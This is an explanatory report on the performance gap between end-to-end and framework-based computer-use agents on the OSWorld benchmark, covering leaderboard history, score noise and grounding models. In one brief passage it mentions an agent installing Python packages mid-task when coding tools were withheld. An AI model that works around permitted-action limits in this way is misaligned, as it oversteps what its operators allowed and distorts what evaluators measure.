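# End-to-end and framework-based computer-use agents: how large the performance gap is and what explains it

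## The two designs and the benchmark that compares them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a computer's ordinary software. It takes a written instruction, usually along with screenshots, and outputs clicks and keystrokes. Developers build these agents in two main ways. In an end-to-end agent (also called a "native agent"), one model turns the instruction, the screenshot and the record of earlier steps directly into an action. In a framework-based agent, developers add components around one or more models, such as a planner, a separate model that locates items on the screen, a memory or a checker. During 2025, framework-based agents had a clear lead on OSWorld, the main benchmark for both kinds of agent. In 2026 the lead shrank, briefly reversed, and then returned in a different form. The size of the remaining gap and the explanation for it depend partly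 on what counts as a framework, which people define differently.

### Screenshot, decision, action

Both designs run the same loop, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe in *OSWORLD* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. At each step the agent receives an observation and produces an action that the computer can execute, such as `click(300, 540)` or the key combination Ctrl+Alt+T. The computer changes state, and the agent receives a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done, declares it impossible, or uses up its step budget, the largest number of actions it may take. Xie and colleagues model this as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the screen doesn't show everything about the computer's state. For example, a document looks much the same on screen whether or not the latest changes have been saved.

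The observation usually centers on a screenshot. Some agents also get the accessibility tree, a text listing of the windows, buttons and fields on the screen with their labels and positions. A model that can't read images can work from the tree alone. But Xie and colleagues point out that some software supports the tree badly, and that it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (the small units in which a model reads text). They expected agents to end up working from screenshots alone, even though that was the weakest setting in their tests. So far they seem to be right, since none of the top entries in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, uses the tree.

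The agent also needs some record of what it has already done. One screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running its Claude models on a desktop. So agents tend to keep only a few, and they lose anything that appeared on screen earlier unless they wrote it down. Xie and colleagues gave their agents the three most recent observations and actions. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark that spans several operating systems, still defaults to the current screenshot plus the last three steps.

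### One function or two

Call the instruction $Q$, the observation at step $t$ $o_t$, and the history $h_t$. An end-to-end agent is then a single function, or policy, that returns an action:

$$a_t = \pi(Q, o_t, h_t)$$

Most current models write some reasoning before they act. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, which describes an end-to-end model from ByteDance, include this "thought" in the formula. With $z_t$ for the thought, their agent samples from

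$$P(z_t, a_t \mid Q, h_t, o_t)$$

where $h_t$ keeps every earlier thought and action but only the last few screenshots.

The best-known alternative is the planner-grounder split. Grounding means turning a description such as "the Save button" into exact screen coordinates, and a grounding model is one that developers have trained specially for this. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-EPG*, give the cleanest statement of the split. They break an action into three pieces: its type (click, type, scroll), its value (the text to enter, say) and its coordinates. The planner $\pi$ supplies the first two along with a plan in words, $p_t$:

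$$p_t,\; a_t^{type},\; a_t^{value} = \pi(Q, o_t, h_t)$$

The grounding model $\phi$ supplies the coordinates from the screenshot and the plan:

$$a_t^{coor} = \phi(o_t^{vision}, p_t)$$

The harness, the software that connects the models to the machine, puts the pieces together and executes the result.

It's tempting to say that one design plans before it points and the other does not. That isn't quite the difference. By the ordinary chain rule of probability, the end-to-end formula factors into

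$$P(z_t \mid Q, h_t, o_t)\; P(a_t \mid z_t, Q, h_t, o_t)$$

so a model that writes a thought and then a click is also planning first. What changes is the information available at the moment of pointing. In the second factor the instruction and the history are still there. In $\phi$ they have disappeared, and only the picture and the plan remain. The split is in effect a bet that a well-written plan makes the rest of the context unnecessary. For "click the Save button" the bet is safe. For "click the other one" it fails.

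In return, a developer can use a strong general reasoning model as the planner even if it is bad at producing coordinates. Qin and colleagues note that datasets for separate components are also relatively easy to assemble, whereas an end-to-end model needs recordings that contain perception, reasoning, memory and action together. They still prefer the end-to-end route, because an error in any one module can make the whole pipeline fail and because the hand-written workflow needs fixing whenever the software changes. Researchers disagree about which way the field is heading. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift towards modular designs because single models generalise poorly to unfamiliar interfaces, while Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse*, describe a shift towards native agents because errors accumulate across modules.

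### A spreadsheet edit, done both ways

Suppose a household budget is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program, with months down the side and categories along the top. The agent is told, "Change the March rent to 450 and save the file." The March rent is in cell C4. Because the file is in Excel's format, the save command opens a dialog for choosing whether to keep that format. A run without mistakes looks like this, with invented coordinates.

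| Step | End-to-end agent | Planner | Grounding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: March rent is in C4. Click (412, 231) | Plan: "the cell in column C, row 4". Type: click | (412, 231) |
| 2 | Type 450 and Enter | Type: type. Value: 450 and Enter | No location needed |
| 3 | Press Ctrl+S | Type: key press. Value: Ctrl+S | No location needed |
| 4 | Click (655, 540) | Plan: "the button that keeps the Excel format". Type: click | (655, 540) |
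| 5 | Declare the task done | Declare the task done | No location needed |

Some mistakes are possible with either design. The agent can misread the table and pick February's row, or it can stop after step 3 with the dialog still open, so the file keeps the old figure even though the screen shows the new one.

The end-to-end agent's typical error occurs in step 1. Its thought names C4, but it clicks a few pixels too low and selects C5. Spreadsheet cells are small and look alike, and Anthropic's documentation lists selecting them as a known difficulty for Claude. The next screenshot would show the wrong cell highlighted, so the agent could recover. But the same documentation warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked and continues without checking the result.

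Splitting the work leaves a misplaced click just as possible and adds a weak point at the handover, where even a correct plan can be useless to the grounding model. If the planner writes "the March rent cell", the grounding model has to read the table itself, which is closer to the planner's job than to its own. If the planner writes "the cell that says 400" and three cells contain 400, the grounding model has no instruction or history to help it choose, and the equation allows it to output only a pair of coordinates.

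Some frameworks soften this with several grounding tools. In *OS-Symphony* (2026), a general tool handles descriptions of screen elements, while a second one, built on text recognition, places the cursor before or after a given phrase. And there is a way around pointing altogether. An agent that may take coding actions, meaning scripts or shell commands in place of clicks, can open the file in Python, set C4 to 450 and save it. No grounding is involved. (The copy open in Calc would still show the old figure, though, and saving from that window would overwrite the new one.)

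### Split, framework, harness

The planner-grounder split is one kind of framework. Many frameworks add other components, such as a memory of earlier tasks, a second model that checks whether a step worked, or a selector that picks the best of several rollouts (complete attempts at the task). A developer can add any of these to a model that does its own grounding. If such a system beats a bare model, the result alone is not evidence about grounding.

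Even the purest end-to-end agent has a harness. In the set-up Anthropic describes, the developer's application takes the screenshot, shrinks it to fit the model's image limits, sends it to the model, and converts the returned coordinates back to the real screen before clicking. In Anthropic's sample code, a screen of 1512 by 982 pixels is scaled by about 0.88, so a click that the model places 440 pixels down the screenshot belongs 500 pixels down the screen. An application that skips the conversion will click 60 pixels too high, about three rows up in a typical spreadsheet. The result looks like bad grounding even though the model's coordinates were correct.

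Harness choices can change scores even without such a bug. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, report that prompt format, coordinate convention, image resolution and sampling settings each shift reported accuracy by several points, and that papers often omit these details. When an end-to-end agent and a framework are evaluated in different papers, a difference of two or three points may come entirely from these choices.

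Whether a system is end-to-end or a framework depends on what each model call receives, not on how many models the system has. A single model can be called twice, first to plan and then to locate the target. If the second call receives only the screenshot and the plan, as in Co-EPG, the system is a framework even though it has one set of weights. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues train two specialised models for OmegaUse, one for grounding and one for navigation, but the navigation model's actions already include click coordinates, so OmegaUse fits the end-to-end definition at run time.

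Sources differ on whether a model that can also write code counts as end-to-end. Anthropic's quick-start example gives Claude a command line and a text editor as well as the mouse and keyboard. This agent is end-to-end by the definition above, because one model still goes straight from observation to action. Yutori, however, keeps a separate "end-to-end" ranking that leaves out any model with a coding action, including AutoGLM-OS and Coasty CUA, which the official results class as models and not as frameworks. Yutori's stricter rule has some merit, because extra actions raise scores in both designs. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave agents ready-made functions that act on an application without clicking, and nearly all the agents, of both designs, scored higher than with the screen alone. Comparing an agent that writes code with one that only clicks therefore measures the effect of the action set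 along with that of the design.

Some frameworks use a planner that could do the pointing itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produces its own click coordinates, and it appears in the official results both alone and inside a framework from a company called Pointer. The combined system counts as framework-based because of what Pointer added, whichever part does the clicking. Pairs like this are the most useful evidence because the underlying model stays the same. This pair isn't perfectly matched, though, because Pointer's entry is marked in the results as using coding actions and the bare model's entry is not.

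### OSWorld

Xie and colleagues, mostly at the University of Hong Kong, built OSWorld to test agents on a real operating system instead of a simulated website. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Of these, 268 use one application and 101 use several. The applications include Chrome, LibreOffice, the Thunderbird mail client and the GIMP image editor. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible because they require features that don't exist, and the agent earns credit by declaring them infeasible. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the tasks and their checks.

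Each task starts from a configuration file that sets up the virtual machine. In one bookkeeping example, the setup downloads a spreadsheet and receipts, then opens the spreadsheet. When the agent stops, a script brings the spreadsheet window to the front, fetches the finished file, and compares a range of cells with a reference copy. Success rate, the main metric, is the share of tasks whose final state passes the check. The score doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state, so an agent that needs fifteen clicks gets the same credit as one that uses a line of Python.

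Epoch AI, a research group, went through every OSWorld task by hand and found that about 15% needed only a terminal. For another 30%, a script could replace much of the intended clicking. A higher score on OSWorld may therefore reflect better programming and no improvement in handling a screen. Leaving out the coding tools doesn't fully prevent agents from using code. Epoch AI found Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets in the middle of a task. The tasks are also short. The median task takes at least six clicks, text entries or key commands, and only 5% take more than 50. About a tenth of the tasks had serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer.

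Human testers, students who had not seen the tasks before, completed 72.36% of them, with a median time just under two minutes. The best agent in the 2024 paper, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree as text, completed 12.24%. The best agent working from screenshots alone completed 5.80%, so the gap between humans and agents that use a screen is wider than the often-quoted comparison of 72.36% with 12.24% suggests. Xie and colleagues attributed much of the low score to grounding, since the models struggled to turn what was in the screenshot into precise coordinates, and a separate grounding model therefore looked like the obvious fix.

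### What the 2025 revision changed

On 28 July 2025 the maintainers replaced the tasks with a corrected set, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). About ten people had spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems. Websites had changed their layout or begun blocking automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checks rejected correct work. One task, for example, was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the revised check accepts the result whether or not the agent also double-spaced the empty line between them. The lab also moved the benchmark to the cloud, where up to 50 machines can run in parallel, which cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

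Accounts differ on how extensive the changes were. XLANG Lab says that it mainly altered the checks and changed the task descriptions only when necessary. Epoch AI says that the update affected most task instructions, and that about another 10% have changed since. On either account, scores from before July 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. XLANG Lab also still measures agents against the 72% that people scored in the original study, which used the unrevised tasks, including the faulty ones. People might well do better on the corrected set. This matters because the best agents now exceed 72%, scoring more than 85% in July 2026 according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). The lab released a longer and harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

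The revision also introduced centrally verified results. XLANG Lab runs agent code that developers submit, though trusted institutions may submit their own logs instead. Developers may still leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive and report results on the other 361. For an agent that would have failed all eight, this raises a score of 60% to 61.3%.

*OSWorld*'s maintainers sort the verified entries on the benchmark's website into three categories. A "general model" has broad abilities, and developers prompt it to use a computer. A "specialized model" is trained specifically as a computer-use agent. An "agentic framework" organises one or more such models into a structured workflow, commonly with a GPT-family model as planner and a more specialised one as grounder. Roughly, general and specialised models are the end-to-end agents, and agentic frameworks are the framework-based ones.

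The labels "general" and "specialised" distinguish entries by training rather than design, and the boundary between them is not firm. The results list one 2025 version of UI-TARS as general and a later one as specialised. For a fair comparison, the labels probably matter less than three other columns in the same results, which record whether an entry used the accessibility tree, coding actions or several rollouts per task.

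## How large the gap has been since 2025

When XLANG Lab released the corrected benchmark in July 2025, the leading frameworks scored 45–61%, higher than any end-to-end agent. The stronger general models scored 35–44% and specialised models 25–40%. By August 2026 the best framework had reached 90.2% and the best end-to-end agent 86.0%. Between those dates, the gap varied from almost 25 points in the frameworks' favour to about 2 points against them.

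### Best against best

The table below shows the highest score each design had reached by each date in Yutori's copy of the official results. A positive gap means that the framework was ahead. The end-to-end column follows Yutori's strict rule, which excludes models that can run code. The last column shows the gap without frameworks that used coding actions or several rollouts per task.

| Date | Best framework | Best end-to-end agent | Gap (points) | Gap without code or repeated rollouts |
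|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Jul 2025 | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | +12.1 | +12.1 |
| 4 Aug 2025 | CoAct-1, 60.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | +16.9 | +12.1 |
| 4 Oct 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% | OpenCUA-72B, 45.0% | +24.9 | +11.0 |
| 31 Oct 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | +7.0 | −6.9 |
| 24 Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, 72.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | +9.7 | +4.2 |
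| 25 Feb 2026 | Lenovo's HIPPO with Claude Opus 4.5, 74.5% | Kimi K2.5, 63.3% | +11.2 | +3.8 |
| 8 Mar 2026 | HIPPO, 74.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | +2.4 | −5.0 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Laiye's OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% | H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | −2.1 | −13.3 |
| 21 May 2026 | Pointer with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | +3.2 | −13.3 |
| 25 Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 80.7% | +9.5 | −13.6 |
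| 1 Aug 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | +4.2 | −18.9 |

Counting code-running models as end-to-end would change only two rows. AutoGLM-OS, at 48.0%, would cut the early October gap to 21.9 points, and Coasty CUA, at 82.8%, would cut the late July 2026 gap to 7.4.

Much of the widest gap comes from entry dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's version name includes the date 29 September 2025, so the model already existed when Agent S3 reached the board on 4 October, but its verified entry is from the end of that month. Steel (2026), which keeps a public *OSWorld* tracker of mostly self-reported scores, lists Anthropic's own figure for the model as 61.4%. Using that figure in the October row reduces the gap from 24.9 points to 8.5.

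The board also contains only what developers submit. R&D World (2026) lists 78.7% from OpenAI for GPT-5.5, which has no verified entry. OSAgent's developer reported a score of 76.26% in October 2025. The AGI Company describes OSAgent as a reasoning model trained further by reinforcement learning, in a loop that runs the agent, scores the result and updates the model. This description suggests that OSAgent is end-to-end but doesn't settle it. If it is, and if its score would have survived verification, the end-to-end side took the lead six months earlier than the table shows.

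Little seems to have changed since August. Steel's tracker, which runs to 11 October 2026, ranks Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first with a self-reported 86.1%, 0.1 points above Claude Fable 5's verified score. The tracker omits Intelligence-Indeed, which would otherwise rank above Qwen3.8-Max.

In the last column, which excludes agents that can write code, end-to-end agents overtook frameworks in March 2026 and now lead by 18.9 points. This lead may be misleading because it compares an August 2026 model with a framework from December 2025, UiPath's Screen Agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. No later framework without coding actions has beaten its 67.1%. The column does show that every framework to have held the overall lead since August 2025 could run code.

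### One model, with and without a framework

"The gap" can also mean how much a framework changes the score of the model it is built on, which can be a very different number. On 31 July 2025, the best framework was 12.1 points ahead of the best end-to-end agent but 33.0 points ahead of its underlying model, o3, which scored 23.0% alone. In May 2026, the gap between the best framework and the best end-to-end agent was 3.2 points, while Pointer's other entry beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone by 9.4 points.

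*StateAct* (2026) reports that its framework raised the score of SFR-CUA, a smaller model with 31 billion parameters, from 66.9% to 81.1% on OSWorld-Verified. It also reports gains of 10.3 points on WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, and 16.0 points on AndroidWorld, which tests phone use. A comparison of only the leading scores, like the table above, would miss the OSWorld-Verified gain because Pointer had already reached 83.6%.

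Comparing the top framework with the top end-to-end agent can't show what causes the gap, because they differ in too many ways at once. The clearest case is October 2025, when the gap fell from 24.9 points to 7.0 entirely because of new end-to-end entries. The best framework score stayed at 69.9% all month, and frameworks had not become less useful. Framework developers can also build on the newest general models, so a better Claude can raise scores for both kinds of agent, at different times and by different amounts, depending on who submits what.

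Comparing a model's score on its own with its score inside a framework avoids this problem, but the leaderboard has few entries that allow it. Among the leading frameworks whose model is listed, only Agent S2.5 uses a model that also has its own entry. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 appear only inside frameworks. The model used by the current leader, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, is not listed.

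Even comparing the same model with and without a framework can overstate the framework's benefit if the model is poor at using a computer on its own. A framework has more to fix in a model that reasons well but clicks inaccurately than in one that developers have already trained to use a computer. A single figure for what frameworks add would therefore mostly depend on which models someone chose to test.

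### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a performance difference to an agent's design, a tester would need to keep six other things the same: the underlying model, the step budget, the permitted actions, the number of rollouts, the inputs and the grader. The official results have separate columns for several of these, so readers can get a sense of how much they matter.

A larger step budget can raise scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, though Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with 100 steps than with 50. In early August 2025 the best framework's lead grew with the budget, from 10.5 points at 15 steps to 12.5 at 50 and 18.5 at 100. All the 2026 leaders in the table had 100 steps, which removes most of this effect. But equal budgets don't allow equal amounts of work, because a script that fills forty spreadsheet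 cells counts as one step, the same as a single click.

The most common mismatch between frameworks and models is in the actions they are permitted. Nine of the ten highest-scoring framework entries could run code, but only one of the ten highest-scoring entries that the benchmark's maintainers classify as models, Coasty CUA, could do so. Epoch AI also noticed that agents with code-execution tools score considerably higher on the official leaderboard. This doesn't show that code execution explains the lead, since those agents usually have the other parts of a framework as well.

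The *OSWorld-MCP* benchmark removes part of the mismatch by giving every agent the same ready-made functions. On the *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard*, the framework Agent S2.5 beats Claude Sonnet 4 by 6.8 points at 15 steps and 6.2 at 50, somewhat less than its leads of 7.8 and 10.3 points on OSWorld-Verified. The comparison still doesn't control for the underlying models, and different teams ran the two evaluations.

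Repeated rollouts are rarer, used by two of the ten best framework entries and none of the ten best models. Both entries are versions of Agent S3, which made ten attempts at each task and submitted the one that a selector preferred. This mattered most in late 2025, when those two entries held the lead. At the end of October, the best framework limited to one rollout was GTA1 with GPT-5, which scored 63.4%, half a point above Claude Sonnet 4.5. The leading framework entry, which made ten attempts per task, scored 6.5 points higher than GTA1, bringing that month's gap to 7 points.

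The wording of a task also affects some agents more than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, rewrote OSWorld's instructions to state what the grading script would check. GPT-5, using the action space and grounding of Agent S3, rose from 57.6% to 68.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in its own standard set-up, rose from 70.2% to 73.1%. The gap between them shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0, although neither agent had changed. This is a problem for the OSWorld leaderboard, because Epoch AI found that the maintainers kept revising instructions after July 2025, and agents entered a year apart may have faced different wording.

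The grader matters for similar reasons. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure, against 83.4% on ordinary OSWorld. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) judged that the standard scripts had wrongly graded 17.5% of the OSWorld failures it sampled. Errors that affect both designs equally would mostly cancel out in a comparison, but if agents that write code find more unusual solutions, a grader that wrongly rejects such solutions might bias the comparison against them.

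Before the verified board existed, testers may have run agents on different computers. XLANG Lab reported that scores had come to depend on the machine's speed, and that some groups altered tasks to get higher results. Central evaluation removed much of both problems, which is a good reason to prefer the verified scores even though they leave out many systems.

### How precise the scores are

Most entries on the board are single runs, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 does not show that their scores are stable. For entries with repeated runs, the standard deviation ranges from 0.2 to 2.2 points. The best-measured entry, Agent S3 with GPT-5 and one rollout per task, has a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs.

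There's a simple way to see where a figure of that size comes from. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an agent passes task $i$ on a given run. If the $n$ tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its success rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Tasks that the agent always passes or always fails add nothing to the variation in its total score between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-5 in Agent S3 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% every time. The result therefore varied on about 42% of tasks, or roughly 150 of 361. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of passing each of these, the standard deviation of its total score would be about 1.7 points, close to the 1.5 on the leaderboard. An agent can thus be quite unreliable on individual tasks and still have a fairly steady total score.

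*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual interface components, ran four small models twice on 278 tasks. No overall pass rate moved by more than 1.4 points. For one model, 9% of the tasks changed outcome between runs, but here too the changes mostly cancelled out. Scores on coding benchmarks can vary more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair problems.

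When two agents have one run each, noise in both runs affects the difference between their scores. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points per run, the standard deviation of the difference is about 2.1 points, and two equally good agents would score more than 4.2 points apart about one time in twenty. With the largest standard deviation on the board, 2.2 points, that threshold rises to 6.1 points. These thresholds are rough because several of the standard deviations come from only two runs, but they give a usable range.

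Simular announced on its *gui agents* page in December 2025 that Agent S3 was the first agent to surpass human-level performance on OSWorld, with a score of 72.60%. That score comes from a single evaluation run and is 0.24 points above the human figure of 72.36%, a margin smaller than one task, which is worth about 0.28 points.

Changes in set-up can move a score more than chance does. According to Steel's tracker, Anthropic's figure for Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4% after the company revised its harness. Anthropic reports 78.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the revised harness, while the board lists 72.1%. The largest disagreement is over Kimi K2.5, which is listed at 63.3% on the board but averaged 50.8% in repeated runs by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. Run-to-run variation can't plausibly explain a difference of 12.5 points, so the two evaluations must have differed in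 some other way.

Comparing only the top entries also introduces a bias. Each side's top score is the highest of many noisy scores, so luck has probably inflated it. If many more frameworks than end-to-end agents enter in a given period, the top framework score will tend to be inflated more.

On these numbers, the frameworks' leads of 12.1 points in July 2025, 16.9 in August, 24.9 in early October and 9.7 in December are well outside run-to-run noise. The early October lead would still be if Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been entered on time. The 7.0-point lead at the end of October clears the noise threshold by less, and is only slightly larger than the shifts that a new harness has produced. The gaps of 11.2 points in February 2026 and 9.5 in late July 2026 are also outside the noise.

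The three gaps between March and May 2026 were 2.4, −2.1 and 3.2 points, and the change of leader in April is especially doubtful. Holo3's 80.4% is the average of two runs with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the lower run scored between 78 and 79%, about level with OpenAPA's 78.3%. The two systems are better described as tied that month.

The August 2026 gap is 4.2 points, right at the lower threshold, and is based on a single run of each system. With Anthropic's own five-run average for Claude Fable 5, 85.0%, the gap would be 5.2 points. The framework probably still leads, but repeating both evaluations a few times could easily halve or double the gap.

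## o3 with and without a separate grounding model

One explanation for the frameworks' early lead is that end-to-end agents knew what to click but missed it. OpenAI's general reasoning model o3 allows a fairly direct test, because the benchmark's maintainers ran it in July 2025 both alone and with Jedi, a grounding model with 7 billion parameters. Yutori's copy of the results gives these success rates:

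| Step budget | o3 alone | o3 with Jedi | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | +33.3 |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | +33.4 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | +28.0 |

With a separate grounding model, o3's score more than doubled at every step budget. With 15 steps, o3 alone barely beat an agent that declares every task impossible. Such an agent would score about 8%, because about 8% of the tasks are impossible. All six scores come from single runs, but the differences are several times larger than run-to-run noise.

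o3 alone kept improving up to 100 steps, while the version with Jedi gained only 0.4 points after step 50. A likely reason is that o3 alone used many of its steps to click again after a miss.

### Whether the two set-ups match

The six entries are comparable on their recorded settings. None used the accessibility tree, coding actions or multiple rollouts, and Xie and colleagues say on the benchmark's website that their team runs official evaluations under "unified settings and environment". *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes Jedi's framework as only a planner and a grounding model, with no memory module, checker or selector that could account for the gain.

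The two setups could still differ in their prompts or in how many past screenshots the model receives, since the results don't report either. Their output formats must differ, because an agent working alone on OSWorld writes its clicks as Python code, whereas the planner describes its target in a sentence. Writing that description might itself help.

Jedi may also have had an advantage on OSWorld. Its lead developer, Tianbao Xie, also leads OSWorld, and part of its training data came from screenshots of agents running OSWorld tasks. Those screenshots were labeled with automatically detected element positions, not task solutions, but they gave Jedi practice on the programs in the test. It could help less on unfamiliar software. These differences might explain a few points of the gap, but probably not all 28.

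### Why general models clicked in the wrong place

The idea that pointing was the weak part is older than OSWorld. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou et al., 2024) introduced SeeAct, a web agent in which GPT-4V described each action in words. About half the tasks succeeded when people carried out the descriptions by hand, but far fewer did when automatic methods had to find the described element. Later that year, Gou, Wang and colleagues released the grounding model UGround, which made it possible to split planning from grounding without access to a web page's underlying code.

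One of several handicaps for general models at the time was that they wrote coordinates as text. Epoch AI explains that models in OSWorld act by writing Python commands for the mouse and keyboard, so a click position is a string of digits. Ordinary language-model training treats each token as right or wrong, with no partial credit for a close number. A model that writes 940 instead of 540 gets much the same correction as one that writes 541, although only the first would miss the button.

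Image resolution was another problem. In one of Jedi's training examples, a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes about 1,200 image tokens, so each token covers a square roughly 28 pixels wide. A spreadsheet row 20 pixels high is thinner than that, so the model has to work out a position within a single token. Shrinking the screenshot makes this harder. If a harness reduces a screen 3,840 pixels wide to 1,280, a 24-pixel toolbar icon becomes 8 pixels wide.

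Small targets and icons were especially difficult. ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test built from professional desktop software at resolutions up to 4K, scores text targets and icons separately. Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent of early 2025, hit 45.0% of the text targets and 23.0% of the icons. GPT-4o hit 1.3% of the text targets and none of the icons.

Finally, models had seen few examples of precise actions, such as dragging a slider or placing a cursor between two letters. Developers could easily collect element positions from web pages, whose code records where everything is. But Xie, Deng and colleagues point out that models learn to recognise elements only coarsely from this data, which contains little about such actions. People can label the actions by hand, but each label for the developers' own test took about half an hour.

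### How Jedi was built

Xie, Deng and colleagues created the missing data themselves. They divided interfaces into icons, components such as sliders and menus, and whole layouts, and produced examples of each. They collected the icons from code repositories, websites, and the program files of Windows and macOS software.

The researchers built the components from sample code in libraries that web developers use to make interfaces. A language model rewrote the code for an invented purpose, such as a slider that controls an air conditioner. The researchers then displayed the result in a browser and read the exact position of every element from the page, so nobody had to draw boxes by hand. These libraries contain few spreadsheet cells or slide text boxes, so the team added real documents and extracted the positions with software. The layouts came from design templates and screenshots of running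 applications.

GPT-4o and Claude then described what each element looked like and did. In some training examples, the model had to find a location from an instruction, and in others it had to describe the element at a given location. The finished set had 4 million new examples. The team fine-tuned the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, on this set and older datasets. Training the larger version took about 30 hours on 64 GPUs.

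Jedi was tested on OSWorld-G, a benchmark built for the purpose, which has 564 instructions on screenshots from OSWorld runs. An answer is correct if the predicted point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the target. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.4% to 54.1% overall, and from 18.1% to 46.9% on fine manipulation such as selecting a table cell. In 54 of the 564 cases, the instruction names something that isn't on the screen, and the right response is to refuse. Jedi refused in only 7.4% of these cases, even though its training included a 5% sample of the 2.6 million available examples of mismatched instructions. If a planner's instruction names a button that doesn't exist, Jedi will nearly always click somewhere anyway.

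The team also rewrote every instruction so that following it required no knowledge of the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. With these instructions, Jedi's score rose to 63.8%. A planner that can describe what a filter icon looks like can make the grounding model's job easier in the same way, so the improvement in the o3 result comes from both Jedi's accuracy and the way the two models divide the work.

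With GPT-4o as planner, Jedi had a similar effect on OSWorld:

| Planner | Without Jedi | With Jedi-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 27.0% |
| o3 | 23.0% | 51.0% |

The 27.0% is an average over four runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. On WindowsAgentArena, GPT-4o went from 9.4% to 33.7%.

In the table, replacing GPT-4o with o3 adds 18 points without Jedi and 24 with it, nearly as much as the grounding model adds. This comparison is rougher because *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), a later paper on grounding, lists the 27.0% as a result on the original tasks and the 51.0% as one on the corrected tasks. Still, GPT-4o clearly had other problems even with accurate pointing. Its four runs with Jedi averaged about 72% on tasks in the code editor VS Code, but only 12% on tasks that involve several applications and 11% on spreadsheet tasks.

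### Training a model on whether its clicks land

Jedi learned from examples labelled with the correct answer. Savarese and colleagues argue that this kind of training does not quite suit the task. Most grounding models learn to predict the exact centre of a button, and training penalises them for any other point, even though a click near the edge works just as well.

GTA1 uses reinforcement learning instead. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and proposes $N$ points. Point $n$ earns a reward $r_n$ of 1 if it falls inside the target's box and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure then compares each reward with the others in the group:

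$$A_n = \frac{r_n - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. An update makes points with a positive $A_n$ more likely and points with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model proposes eight points and two hit the button. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each hit gets +1.73 and each miss −0.58. If all eight hit, or all eight miss, the rewards are identical and the group teaches the model nothing.

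The method depends on accurate boxes, but automatically collected boxes are sometimes displaced, for instance because the software recorded them while a menu was still moving. Savarese and colleagues therefore ran a separate element detector on each screenshot and discarded examples where no detected box overlapped the recorded one well enough.

The GTA1 paper also tested whether more elaborate rewards help. With the simple click reward, the 7-billion-parameter GTA1 scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Adding a reward for writing out reasoning first reduced this to 46.9%, and adding one for predicting the target's whole bounding box reduced it to 42.2%. Reasoning before clicking seems to be of little use on a single static screenshot.

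By contrast, in a phone-use experiment where the model also received the overall task and its earlier actions, reasoning raised the success rate on AndroidWorld from 39% to 44%, although accuracy on static screens hardly changed. This is some evidence in favor of end-to-end agents, since a separate grounding model doesn't receive that context.

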